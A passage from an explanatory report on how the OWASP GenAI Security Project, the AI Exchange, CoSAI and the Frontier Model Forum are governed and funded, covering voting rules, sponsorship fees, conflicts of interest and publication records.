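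Formal procedure can also be hard for outsiders to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on lobbying in the EU, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of work on the AI Act's standards. After an inquiry, the European Ombudsman wrote in 2026 that the Commission had clarified several points but that "important issues remain to be addressed". Readers can at least see every change to the Exchange's text in its public repository, although its authors discuss the work in a closed channel.

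### Free to contribute, but not free to read

The Exchange is free to read and copy, but the standards it contributed to cost money, even as drafts. Prices started at €149.80 for the European draft, sold by DIN, and €233.60 for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090. These are small sums for a bank, but a volunteer also has to buy the standard to see how it used a paragraph from the Exchange.

A small company can therefore learn about the attacks from the Exchange for free, but may have to pay to see the exact requirements that give it the presumption of conformity. OWASP cannot publish the standard itself, because CEN-CENELEC reserves the rights to the text for its members, but it can explain the committee's decisions in the Exchange. The project's 2026 plans include adding research it did for the European standard to the free guide, which would give some of the benefit to readers who cannot afford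 the standard.

### The certificate based on the Exchange

The AI Exchange is also the basis for the EXIN AI Security Professional certificate, which certifies individuals rather than products or companies. Employing a certified engineer therefore does not guarantee that a supplier's assistant is secure.

EXIN assesses candidates with a 90-minute exam of 40 multiple-choice questions, taken without notes. They need 26 correct answers (65%) to pass. The questions describe a system and a threat, and candidates choose the best decision. EXIN calls the certificate "proof that you can apply AI security principles in production environments", but candidates do not have to attack or repair a system in the exam. The exam can test judgement, such as whether a candidate sees that an attack on a medical device calls for a different response from one on a fraud detector.

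According to EXIN's *The AI security certification the market will ask for*, the company developed the certificate with SIG, which employs van der Veer, and he designed the course material. Accredited training companies teach the course. EXIN presents the credential as independent, and it is useful that an examination company, not the guide's author, tests the candidates. But van der Veer founded the guide, designed the course and co-edits a standard that EXIN cites as a reason to trust both, so these are not three separate endorsements.

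OWASP advertises the certificate on the Exchange's website as the "first and only AI security certification", but EXIN's own page compares it with three others. One is from ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* used the same phrase for that credential. ISACA admits only people who already hold one of two established security certificates, while EXIN has no entry requirements. EXIN acknowledges that its certificate is new and that employers do not yet recognize it as widely as older security certificates.

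## Who decides and who pays in the GenAI Security Project

About 15 people share authority over the GenAI Security Project, whereas much of the authority at the AI Exchange rests with Rob van der Veer. Anyone can contribute to the LLM Top 10 or the Agentic Top 10, but only those 15 or so people have votes that count in project decisions. Since November 2024, companies that mostly sell security products have been paying to sponsor the project.

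### Who has a vote

Under the project's written rules, OWASP's *Project Governance*, contributors need no particular skills and go through no selection process. According to OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, they don't have to join the OWASP Foundation either. They can comment on any decision and cast a non-binding vote.

Three groups have binding votes: the project's board, its core management team, and the leaders of its working groups, which OWASP calls "initiatives". The board approves budgets, settles disputes, deals with sponsors, and appoints core team members to roles such as technical lead. The board and the core team together elect board members to two-year terms.

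The board can change any of these rules on its own. If anyone else proposes a change, the core team must review it and the board must approve it.

OWASP's *Leadership & Contributors* lists 15 initiative leads and core team members, including all five board members. If that list is complete, a candidate for the board needs eight votes when everyone takes part, and the sitting members can supply five of them. A motion at a meeting can pass with five votes, because eight people are enough for the 51% quorum and five are a majority of eight.

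New voters need the approval of people who already have votes, and for good reason. Joining the project is free, so in an open election a company could win seats by signing up a few hundred employees. But contributors unhappy with the board cannot vote it out, because only a two-thirds majority of the board can remove one of its members.

Most decisions never reach a vote. If someone proposes a change on the project's Slack and nobody objects within 72 hours, the project treats the silence as consent. Open-source projects often work this way because volunteers would otherwise spend their time voting on small corrections. But a volunteer who checks Slack once a week can miss a proposal. Decisions about strategy or the project's legal position always require a vote.

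These rules are about running the project. They don't specify who may vote on the order of the risks in a Top 10.

### How a proposal becomes an initiative

Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants the project to publish a guide to securing voice assistants. The proposal would go through these steps:

1. The engineer suggests the idea on Slack and looks for people willing to help.
2. The engineer writes one or two pages on the guide's goals, authors, timetable and costs. Every proposal must include a version that costs nothing.
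3. The core team reviews the proposal and may ask for changes. It aims to finish within four weeks.
4. The engineer submits a final version with firm dates and enough contributors to meet them.
5. The core team and the board vote over 72 hours. A simple majority is enough, which would be eight of the 15.
6. If the vote succeeds, the engineer becomes an initiative lead and joins the core team, with a binding vote on later decisions.
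7. The volunteers write the guide, usually in four rounds of work, while the engineer reports to the core team every two weeks. The engineer may also ask outside experts to review the draft.
8. The project publishes the guide under an open licence and names the main contributors in it.

If the engineer later steps down and nobody takes over, the board decides whether to close the initiative.

A newcomer could therefore earn a binding vote in little more than a month without paying anything, and so could a sponsor's employee, in the same way. Requiring every proposal to have a free version is a useful protection because it makes it harder for an initiative to depend on one company's money from the start.

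### The Foundation above the project

The OWASP Foundation, to which the project belongs, chooses its leaders differently. According to OWASP's *Global Board*, the Foundation's members elect seven directors for two-year terms. The directors usually meet monthly, in public, and the Foundation records the meetings.

The Foundation also defines a member more strictly. Under OWASP's *Membership Policy* (2024), taking part in a project does not make someone a member. Individual membership costs $50 a year, or $20 for a student, with lower prices in developing economies. The Foundation gives some active leaders free membership, but this doesn't include a vote, according to OWASP's slides for its board (2024).

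| | Project board | Foundation board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 7 |
| Who elects them | The sitting board and core team | Paying members |
| Cost of a vote | None, but existing voters must approve the person | Usually $50 a year |
| Who can change the rules | The board alone | The board sets Foundation policy |

Anyone who pays $50 can vote for the Foundation's directors, even if they never contribute. But someone who has worked on the LLM Top 10 since 2023 may have no vote on who runs the project, and paying the $50 would give them a say only over the Foundation.

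The Foundation supports the project with "operational resources", which OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* describes as limited. It employs a director of open-source projects, runs the Slack workspace and invoices sponsors. The Foundation's volunteers were already complaining about a lack of money before the LLM project existed.

### The open letter of 2023

In February 2023, leaders of several OWASP projects sent the Foundation an open letter. Two of its directors, OWASP's founder Mark Curphey and Glenn ten Cate, had co-signed it. OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) reproduces the letter's five demands:

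- a published plan for the community, with the money to carry it out
- a governance structure that gave companies, governments and major sponsors more access
- $5 million to $10 million a year for the signatories' own projects, to pay developers and other staff
- better infrastructure and services
- active management of projects and local chapters

The signatories wanted an answer within 30 days and suggested that they might otherwise build their own community. According to Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023), the Foundation had almost $3 million in cash but had received only $5,368 in income for its flagship projects. All that cash would have funded the signatories' projects for about seven months at the lower figure.

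The demand about governance was the hardest to reconcile with OWASP's principles. According to the letter, sponsors could have more say without compromising the Foundation's independence from vendors. In OWASP's *February 2023 Continuing Strategy Meeting* (2023), the directors discussed appointing some or all board members instead of electing them. One model was the Open Source Security Foundation, which gives seats to large donors. A milder option was to let the executive director appoint up to two advisers.

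Andrew van der Stock, the executive director, replied for the Foundation in early March. He said it had reformed project funding and had spent twice as much on projects as on chapters in 2022. Robert Klentzeris, the security engineer who wrote the Security Boulevard article, thought the reply lacked detail and asked whether it was "just lip service".

On 16 March, Curphey asked each director what had to change so that the Foundation could respond to the letter. He then resigned from the board, according to OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023). The next month, the volunteers behind SAMM, a method for assessing how well an organisation builds secure software, asked for $800,000 over four years, as OWASP's *April 2023 Agenda/Minutes* (2023) records.

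ZAP, a free tool for testing websites, was one of OWASP's best-known projects until it left in September 2023. Its team expected the Linux Foundation to find money for it, but ZAP (2024) reported the following March that the offer had fallen through. The project needed at least two full-time workers, more than volunteers could provide in their spare time. Checkmarx, a security company, now employs three members of the core team, and the tool is called "ZAP by Checkmarx". According to the project, the core team still controls it.

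The directors disagreed about whether they had dealt with the funding problem. Grant Ongers, who had chaired the board in March, called ZAP's departure "tragic and depressing" in *Vote of no confidence*, a discussion on the board's mailing list (Ongers, 2023). But he told ten Cate that it was "not entirely true" that the board had found no solution.

The Foundation did not adopt the donor model, and its members still elect all seven directors. In OWASP's *April 2026 Videoconference* (2026), the directors discussed an "Industry Advisory Council" as part of a new strategic plan. The council could give companies some of the access the letter asked for, though how much would depend on its members and powers.

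Steve Wilson started the LLM project two months after Curphey resigned. By then, a new OWASP project clearly could not count on the Foundation for large sums.

### What sponsors pay and receive

OWASP launched the project's own sponsorship programme on 19 November 2024, announcing it in the same press release as the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10 (OWASP, 2024). OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* lists the current prices.

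| Size of company | Gold, per year | Silver, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

The most expensive level costs more than the Foundation's own top level of corporate support, which is $25,000 a year according to OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities*.

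Sponsors mainly receive publicity. OWASP puts their logos on the project's website and in each document it publishes, and gives them their own page and a marketing badge. They also get discounts on event sponsorship and can take part in joint webinars. The fee does not include a vote or a seat on the board.

Sponsors' money pays for operations, outreach, education and some research. OWASP gives an initiative to gather data on attacks as one example. Such data counted for a quarter of the 2026 ranking, so sponsors may have helped pay for some of the evidence used to balance the volunteers' votes.

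| Announced | New sponsors |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | HiddenLayer, Lakera, Lasso Security, Mend.io, Palo Alto Networks, Pangea Security, PromptArmor, Prompt Security, Securiti, Snyk, Synack |
| April 2025 | Acuvity, ActiveFence, ByteDance, Cobalt, Protecto, SplxAI, Trend Micro, TrojAI, Unbound Security |
| March 2026 | Apiiro, Capsule, F5, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust, Starseer, Straiker, Tellus Digital |
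| September 2026 | F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security, Mondoo |

OWASP (2025) announced the second group of sponsors, and OWASP announced the third and fourth in 2026. The four announcements name 31 different companies, counting F5 once although it appears as a new sponsor twice. Other companies, including CalypsoAI, have sponsored the project too. Nearly all of the 31 sell security products or services. The most obvious exceptions are ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Fujitsu, although Fujitsu also develops tools that scan AI systems for weaknesses.

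At current prices, the two gold and two silver sponsors announced in September 2026 would bring in between $60,000 and $100,000 a year. That could make a real difference to a volunteer project, but the open letter sought far more for its writers' own projects.

Larger companies have since bought several early sponsors. Check Point bought Lakera, for example, and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. Under OWASP's terms, a sponsor's new owner has 60 days to pay the difference if the combined company belongs in a higher price band, so a startup's fee for silver sponsorship could double from $7,500 to $15,000.

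OWASP treats these purchases as a sign of the project's influence on the market. They may only show that large security companies wanted AI products and bought the startups that had them.

### Where the people with votes work

OWASP promises that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased". The claim about sponsorship is easier to test than the claim that governance is open and unbiased. The promise would mean little if sponsors' employees held many of the binding votes.

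| Person | Role | Employer named by OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Wilson | Board, co-chair | Exabeam |
| Scott Clinton | Board, co-chair | None |
| John Sotiropoulos | Board; agentic security | Deep Cyber, his own company |
| Sandy Dunn | Board; AI governance | Knowtion Health |
| Ads Dawson | Board; technical lead | None |
| Rock Lambros | LLM Top 10 | Zenity, and his own company, RockCyber |
| Rachel James | Threat intelligence | AbbVie |
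| Bryan Nakayama | Threat intelligence | UnitedHealth Group |
| Ron Del Rosario | Agentic security | SAP |
| Helen Oakley | Inventories of AI components | SAP |
| Dmitry Raidman | Inventories of AI components | Cybeats |
| Jason Ross | Red teaming | Salesforce |
| Sonu Kumar | Red teaming | None |
| Emmanuel Guilherme | Data security | An unnamed multinational |
| Talesh Seeparsan | Translation | None |

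None of the employers named here is among the 31 announced sponsors, which is good evidence for OWASP's claim. Six of the ten people with a named employer work for healthcare, pharmaceutical or business software companies, which have their own reasons to want honest advice. James, who also leads the entry on the top-ranked risk, prompt injection, works for AbbVie, a drug company that doesn't sell protection against it.

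But OWASP does not name an employer for five of the 15, including two of the five board members. An older OWASP page lists Dawson's employer as Dreadnode, an AI security company. Clinton's biography mentions board and advisory roles at technology companies without naming them. Those companies may have no connection to any sponsor, and the project could settle this by naming them.

The older page also shows an overlap between sponsors and leaders. It lists Itamar Golan, co-founder and chief executive of Prompt Security, among the people OWASP selected to help govern the project after version 1.0 of the list. Prompt Security became one of the first sponsors in November 2024. Golan's place on the team came from his work on the 2023 list, so the company did not buy it.

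### Opportunity and evidence of influence

Sponsors have many opportunities to influence the lists. Straiker's chief architect describes himself as an active contributor, and NeuralTrust says it both sponsored and contributed to the Agentic Top 10. PromptArmor contributes its threat research. Some sponsors describe a role beyond publicity. SplxAI's chief executive, for example, hoped to "help define the standards" for AI agents. The Foundation encourages this by listing "Shape Industry Standards" among the benefits of partnership, although anyone can contribute to an OWASP standard for free.

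Companies also have a reason to care what the guidance contains. Trend Micro says the LLM Top 10 guides its plans for its main security platform. A company that plans products around the list would benefit from knowing early what the next edition will contain, and contributors can find out from the drafts.

None of this shows that a sponsor changed an entry or its rank. The timing offers a rough test. Sponsorship cannot explain why prompt injection, the risk that many sponsors' products are meant to block, reached first place, because it already ranked first in 2023, before the sponsorship programme existed. It was still first in the 2025 edition, on which volunteers began voting five months before the programme started.

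The 2026 edition is the first that the project produced while it had sponsors, and two of its ranking changes suit them. Excessive Agency rose to third, which helps companies that sell controls for AI agents. Improper Output Handling, which developers can fix in their own code without buying anything, fell to last. Vendor influence could explain these changes, but so could the spread of agents, and the incident data also placed Excessive Agency high. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a breakdown of the votes by type of employer.

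Zenity is the clearest case of a company shaping the project's output. It donated the Agent Control Standard, and its employee Lambros co-leads the LLM Top 10, but it isn't among the announced sponsors. In an organisation that runs on volunteers' work, a company can probably gain more influence by giving its employees time to write than by sponsoring it. OWASP's promise about sponsorship doesn't cover that kind of influence.

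### The directory of products

The project also runs a directory of security products, the *AI Security Landscape*, which lists 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones. OWASP states that a listing is not an endorsement. The directory would be an easy place to favour sponsors in return for their money.

The directory shows little sign of favoring sponsors. Its first 21 entries include three products from the sponsors Straiker and NeuralTrust, and one from CalypsoAI, a former sponsor. Most of the others come from companies that OWASP has not announced as sponsors, such as Radware and Varonis. A small business's tool for testing chatbots is listed in the same format as products from large security companies.

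The directory's weakness is that vendors submit their own entries. OWASP says it reviews each submission for accuracy and rejects any that includes "competitive positioning". Yet the entry for Fiddler AI advertises "the industry's fastest guardrails", and another vendor claims to have the world's largest dataset of its kind. The reviewers either missed these comparisons or apply the rule loosely.

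In *Sponsors and Supporters*, OWASP repeats a more important claim, the "99% detection accuracy" promised in Straiker's description. Palit and Woods's tests of other filters showed that such a figure means little unless readers know which prompts were used to measure it. A buyer who sees the number on OWASP's website may assume that OWASP checked it. The project could ask vendors to link every performance figure to a published test, or remove such figures.

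### What protects the project

The open licence is the strongest protection against corporate control of the LLM Top 10. If a company took over, the volunteers could immediately publish their own version, as long as they credited the source and kept the same licence. But they could not use OWASP's name, which buyers and auditors look for, so their version would carry less authority.

Public drafts also help, because readers can compare versions and ask why an entry changed. But the project writes some documents in GitHub, where anyone can follow the changes, and others in Google Docs, where that may be harder. OWASP names the main contributors in each document, but the names don't show who asked for which changes.

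The Foundation's conflict-of-interest policy seems to fit the project only in part. OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) tells all participants to declare conflicts and to step away from the related discussions and decisions. However, the detailed procedure applies only to directors, officers, employees and members of committees with powers delegated by the board, and only when they have a financial interest in an organisation that has, or is negotiating, a transaction or arrangement with OWASP.

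An employee of a sponsor would meet the second condition, since the employer has an arrangement with OWASP. It is less clear whether the project's board counts as a committee with delegated powers. The detailed procedure would not apply to an engineer at a security company that doesn't sponsor OWASP, even though the company could profit if the engineer voted to give a high rank to the risk that its product blocks.

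The Foundation's own board does use the policy. In April 2026 it voted four to two to hire one of its directors, Harold Blankenship, for operational work. Blankenship did not vote. The resolution barred him from approving his own expenses and from helping to run the next board election if he was still under contract.

That was a simple case, because one person stood to be paid. Conflicts of interest in the LLM Top 10 are spread more widely, since much of the expertise comes from people who sell security. Excluding them all would leave the project with few experts on attacks. A better rule would require anyone with a binding vote to disclose their employer and paid advisory roles, and to abstain from decisions on whether to accept something their employer has donated. The project's written rules contain neither requirement.

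### How the project became a flagship

OWASP gives "flagship" status to the projects it considers most important, including the web Top 10 and ASVS. The GenAI Security Project and the AI Exchange both received it in March 2025. In the announcement, van der Stock said that a flagship project must be mature, active and strategic, and that the Foundation's board votes to confirm each promotion "after a thorough evaluation" (OWASP, 2025).

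The process began with a message on the board's mailing list, *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Springett, 2025). In it, Springett, the vice-chair of the Foundation's board, asked the Foundation's project committee on 25 February to evaluate the LLM project and the AI Exchange. At the time, OWASP classed the LLM project as "Lab" and the AI Exchange as "Incubator", both below "Production".

Clinton offered the committee an updated "business review". He wrote that the project had gained five sponsors in the previous month and was getting more than 1,000 downloads a day of several of its documents. It was also changing its name, partly in response to the committee's earlier comments. These facts help show whether the project is active and popular, but they don't show whether its advice is right.

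The committee declined to make a recommendation. Björn Kimminich explained on 27 February that flagship status no longer depended on a project's maturity level. He said the decision was for the board alone because "strategic or political factors" could be involved, and the committee had no insight into these. Springett replied that the committee's charter still required it to evaluate such requests, and that the Foundation should change the charter if this was no longer true. He said he would put a motion to the board himself.

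OWASP announced the promotion a month later. The board may have examined both projects carefully in that time, but the committee that normally assesses projects had not judged the quality of either for the promotion. The promotion is therefore good evidence that the Foundation considers AI security important, but weak evidence that the LLM Top 10 is more accurate than when the project was a "Lab".

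### How many members there are

In the same discussion, Clinton put the project's community at more than 10,000, counting Slack, LinkedIn and a newsletter. A month later, when the project had become a flagship, OWASP announced "nearly 8,000 active community members". The two figures probably counted different things.

| Date | Size of the community | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 5,500 members | Over 500 experts |
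| February 2025 | More than 10,000 on Slack, LinkedIn and the newsletter | |
| March 2025 | Nearly 8,000 active community members | Over 600 experts |
| March 2026 | More than 25,000 members | |
| September 2026 | More than 30,000 members on LinkedIn | "Hundreds" for the 2026 LLM Top 10 |

Adding up the project's LinkedIn followers, newsletter readers and Slack accounts could count the same person three times. The figure of 30,000 avoids this because it covers only LinkedIn, but it includes people who joined once and never returned.

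The number of contributors has grown much more slowly. It rose from about 500 to 600 between November 2024 and March 2025, when contributors made up 7% to 10% of the announced membership. Even if the "hundreds" of contributors in September 2026 meant 900 people, they would be only 3% of the LinkedIn members. Contributing can mean anything from writing an entry to commenting on a draft, so the number of people who write most of the text is smaller still.

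The project's figures, such as "30,000 members", also can't be compared with the Foundation's. OWASP counts only people who have paid for membership or been granted it, and in 2025 it counted 5,220 memberships in the whole Foundation. It appears that only 15 people can elect the project's board, so almost none of the 30,000 choose its leaders.

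## A sponsor-funded consortium compared with OWASP

Companies can sponsor both the GenAI Security Project and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that also publishes free guidance on AI security, but only CoSAI gives sponsors a vote in return for their fee. OASIS Open, a standards consortium with its own procedure for approving documents, hosts CoSAI.

CoSAI launched with 14 founding sponsors on 18 July 2024, almost a year after version 1.0 of the LLM Top 10. CoSAI lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as Premier sponsors, its top level. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI were among the other eight. Two months later the group had more than 30 partners, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024).

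### What CoSAI has published

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) complained that developers faced a "patchwork of guidelines and standards" and limited its own work to security risks specific to AI, such as model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection. It ruled out misinformation, hallucinations, bias and the use of AI to write malware. OWASP's volunteers have argued since 2023 over whether false answers belong on a security list, whereas CoSAI excluded them before it began work. CoSAI can't easily add them later, because under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) a project may clarify or narrow its scope but not widen it.

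CoSAI was late in surveying three subjects it had planned to cover by the end of 2024: the AI supply chain, defence against attackers who use AI, and governance. Kalkine Media's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk*, a copy of a press release, describes a paper on the supply chain as the group's first survey. CoSAI's *News & Blogs* dates the release to 26 June 2025, 11 months after CoSAI's launch. The group has published more regularly since then.

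| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Paper on the AI supply chain | Risks from outside components, and controls |
| July 2025 | Principles for agentic systems | Designing secure agents |
| September 2025 | *Signing ML Artifacts* | Detecting changes to a model |
| October 2025 | *AI Incident Response Framework* | What to do after an attack |
| January 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* | Connections between assistants and tools |
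| March 2026 | *The Future of Agentic Security* | Groups of agents in companies |
| April 2026 | *Agentic Identity and Access Management* | Who an agent is and what it may do |
| May 2026 | *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Which company is responsible for what |
| September 2026 | *Zero Trust for AI Systems*; MCP Security 2.0 | Access rules outside the model; auditing MCP |
| October 2026 | Artifact Integrity Maturity Model | How much assurance a supply chain needs |

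CoSAI's review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026) lists the papers from September 2025 to May 2026, and the later ones appear in CoSAI's *Blog Post*. None of them is a short ranked list. The first MCP paper covers twelve threat categories and nearly forty individual threats, which is useful to an engineer who runs an MCP server but too much for a contract clause or an opening slide.

The group has also had to move from describing risks to giving auditors something to check. After members presented the MCP paper at a conference, most questions were about identity and permissions, such as what happens when an agent passes a user's authority through five systems instead of one. CoSAI advertised version 2.0 as a model "you can actually audit against". OWASP responded to the same need with AISVS.

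CoSAI and OWASP govern themselves differently but agree on the main technical question about securing an agent. CoSAI's zero trust paper argues that permission checks can't be left to the model, and the 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 gives the same advice.

### What sponsors pay and what they get

CoSAI's *Join Us* sets out the annual fees.

| Sponsor | Fee per year |
|---|---|
| Premier | $70,000 |
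| General, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General, 500 to 1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General, 100 to 499 employees | $12,500 |
| General, 10 to 99 employees | $6,300 |
| General, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Academic bodies, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies | $1,300 |

Every sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board, which approves official documents, sets strategy and decides which texts to submit to bodies such as ISO. Sponsors also help choose the Technical Steering Committee, which directs the technical work, and they can vote on standards from other OASIS projects unrelated to AI.

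Premier sponsors don't get an extra vote. A large company that chooses Premier over General pays $38,500 more, and much of what that buys seems to be prominence. In its September 2024 press release, for example, OASIS named four new Premier sponsors in the headline and 16 other companies underneath. A startup with nine employees gets the same vote as Google for $2,600, about a third of the price of the cheapest GenAI Security Project sponsorship.

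Money still gives sponsors influence when their votes are equal. The June 2025 press release lists 11 Premier sponsors, who would together pay $770,000 a year at current prices. If the only other sponsors were 20 companies with 10 to 99 employees, paying $126,000 between them, the Premier sponsors would provide 86% of the money but have 11 of the board's 32 votes, one of which belongs to the technical committee. The small companies could outvote the Premier sponsors, but everyone on the board would know that CoSAI would lose most of its budget if the Premier sponsors left.

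### What people can do without paying

CoSAI describes technical participation as "free and open to all developers", and its rules support this. Anyone may comment on a draft in the public repositories. Anyone who signs a contributor agreement may propose text, and an unpaid contributor can become a maintainer, who accepts or rejects changes.

Suppose the hospital engineer who wanted to write a guide to securing voice assistants went to CoSAI instead of OWASP. If the engineer wrote on the hospital's behalf, the hospital would also have to sign an agreement, and OASIS would have to decline the contribution without it. That is an obstacle for someone whose employer's lawyers are slow. No such step appears in the GenAI Security Project's rules for newcomers.

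The volunteers would write the guide in a public repository, and the maintainers would mark a fixed version for approval. The board would have to give all contributors at least 14 days' notice before it decided, normally by consensus. If the board approved the version, it would become an official release.

The board could go further and make the guide a "Project Specification". That takes two approvals, one for a draft and one for the final text, each after 14 days' notice. The final ballot stays open for at least seven days and needs a special majority, so the process takes at least 35 days. With three statements that the specification was in use, the board could then put it forward as an OASIS standard, which requires a public review. The GenAI Security Project treats 72 hours without a reply on Slack as approval for many decisions.

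The engineer could have written most of the guide and still have no vote on whether to publish it. The technical committee can't approve it either, because OASIS reserves that decision for the board. Votes on the board cost money, with one narrow exception for the voting representative sent by the technical committee. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* explains that the committee has appointed seats for academic, non-profit and government members, one of whom could in principle become that representative without a sponsor's fee.

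"Pay to join" therefore describes CoSAI's technical work poorly, though it fits the governing board, where companies have to pay for their seats. Both groups let outsiders write but leave the final decision to a smaller number of people, so they differ only in degree. Organisations buy a binding vote at CoSAI, while newcomers to OWASP get one by doing work that the existing voters approve of.

### The Frontier Model Forum

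The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for developers of the most advanced AI models, is a stricter case. It launched in July 2023. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a committee of the US Congress in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

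Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires proof that a company can develop or deploy frontier models, published guidelines on their risks, safety reviews that can delay a release, and at least three years of financial support. For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so the threshold rises as models improve. A hospital, a university or a maker of AI filters could not meet this threshold, even if it were willing to pay.

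| | GenAI Security Project | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Anyone | Anyone who signs an agreement | Mainly the Forum and its members |
| Who has a binding vote | About 15 individuals | One person per sponsor, plus one from the technical committee | Members' representatives |
| What money buys | Publicity | A board seat, votes and publicity | Membership, if the company also qualifies |
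| Months from launch to first guidance | About 2½ | About 11 | 20, to its agreement on sharing information |
| Non-public information | No formal channel | None; discussion must be public | Shared among members |
| Staff | Shared with the rest of OWASP | OASIS staff, whom sponsors help pay for | Its own |
| Licence | Credit, and the same licence for adaptations | Credit only, for documents | Some material public, some confidential |
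| Citations by others | Governments, auditors and many vendors | Unclear | Unclear |

The Forum's 20 months are not really comparable with the other two figures, because a legal agreement between competitors is different work from a paper. The row on citations is also uneven, since CoSAI's first paper came out after the newest sources in HITRUST's table and HITRUST could not have used it. A fair comparison would count how often documents written since 2026 cite each group.

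### Speed, breadth and legitimacy

People who favour open communities usually cite speed first, and OWASP did publish its first LLM Top 10 much sooner after launching the project than CoSAI published its first paper after its own launch. OASIS's notice periods explain only a few weeks of that gap. CoSAI also had to set itself up, and formed its technical committee in October 2024, three months after the launch (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee*, 2024). Steve Wilson joined OWASP when it was already over twenty years old and brought a draft with him.

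CoSAI was not obviously slower than OWASP once it was running. It published its MCP paper in January 2026, and OWASP was promoting its own guide to MCP servers by March. Industry groups can also start quickly. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reported the launch of another alliance on 28 July 2026. A week later it had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its founders presumably prepared much of this in advance, and a proposal is not a reviewed text, but the example makes it hard to argue that company-led groups have to be slow.

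The argument from breadth is better. Students, consultants and hospital engineers can all work their way up in the GenAI Security Project, and its leaders include people from the healthcare and drug industries who buy security products rather than sell them. CoSAI has some breadth too, since its sponsors have included the payments company PayPal, the publisher Thomson Reuters and the browser maker Mozilla. But an individual can't buy a seat on its board, and a small charity would have to pay for one every year.

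It is less clear which organisation is more legitimate. OWASP can reasonably say that nobody's vote depends on a fee, but it has only about 15 binding votes. CoSAI had more than 30 partners within two months, and its rules offer every sponsor a seat without needing existing members' approval. CoSAI may be more legitimate if the test is how many separate organisations have a say, but OWASP is if the test is whether people without money can have one.

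Many of OWASP's volunteers work for vendors, which is the usual objection to its position. This is also true of the AI Exchange, where OWASP lists contributors with their employers. The first three listed work for SIG, Zenjin AI and the consultancy Accenture. Companies pay for much of the writing in both groups, whether or not they also pay a fee.

Each vote in OWASP's GenAI Security Project belongs to a person, so Rock Lambros, who works for Zenity, would keep his if he changed jobs. A vote on CoSAI's board belongs to the sponsor, which can replace its representative at any time. OWASP's arrangement gives an honest engineer more freedom to disagree with an employer. CoSAI's makes interests easier to see, because every sponsor's vote is tied to a named company, while OWASP names no employer for five of its 15 voters.

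CoSAI and OWASP both make their guidance freely available, but CoSAI's licensing is slightly more open. CoSAI publishes its documents under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, and its code under the open-source Apache licence. A consultancy could include a CoSAI checklist in a manual it sells and keep the rest of the manual proprietary. If it adapted the LLM Top 10, it would have to offer the adapted text under OWASP's licence.

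### Money and commitment

CoSAI's fees pay for administration, legal work, events and outreach, which volunteers seldom want to do. OWASP also has paid staff but has less to spend on each project. In its report for 2025, OWASP said it planned to automate routine work with AI so that the community could grow without many more employees. A group that receives $770,000 a year from its largest sponsors alone could have paid for the full-time workers ZAP lacked.

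But a sponsor can stop paying. Intel was a founding Premier sponsor of CoSAI, and the June 2025 press release doesn't list it at that level. The list may be incomplete, or Intel may have left or moved to a cheaper level. The Forum's three-year minimum protects it better against losing sponsors than CoSAI's annual fee protects CoSAI. CoSAI also doesn't seem to use the fees to pay authors, so its papers, like OWASP's, depend on people whose employers give them time to write.

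A consortium can also bring in the firms that have to carry out its advice, which matters for model signing. A developer attaches a digital signature to a model, and the customer's software checks it before running the model, so that an altered copy fails the check. This works only if developers sign their models and customers' software checks the signatures. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA can do much to bring about both, and all three sponsor CoSAI. OpenAI was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, whereas nobody from OpenAI was credited in OWASP's first public draft.

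A company can sponsor a paper without following it, though, and CoSAI's membership page lists benefits and fees but no promise to follow the papers. The three statements of use that OASIS requires for a standard are a better test of commitment. CoSAI could do something similar for its papers by publishing a table of which sponsors sign their public models and which check signatures on the models they download.

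Companies also donate work to both groups. Google gave CoSAI data from its own security framework, including a map of AI risks (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025), and Cisco donated Project CodeGuard in February 2026. According to CoSAI, employees of these two companies co-chair its governing board. Zenity is in a similar position at OWASP, where it donated a specification and has an employee among the project's leaders. CoSAI's fee-paying structure has therefore not removed the problem of donors also holding leadership roles. However, OASIS forbids a project's board from giving any one implementation of a specification privileged status, a sensible protection that OWASP could copy for the Agent Control Standard.

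### Patents

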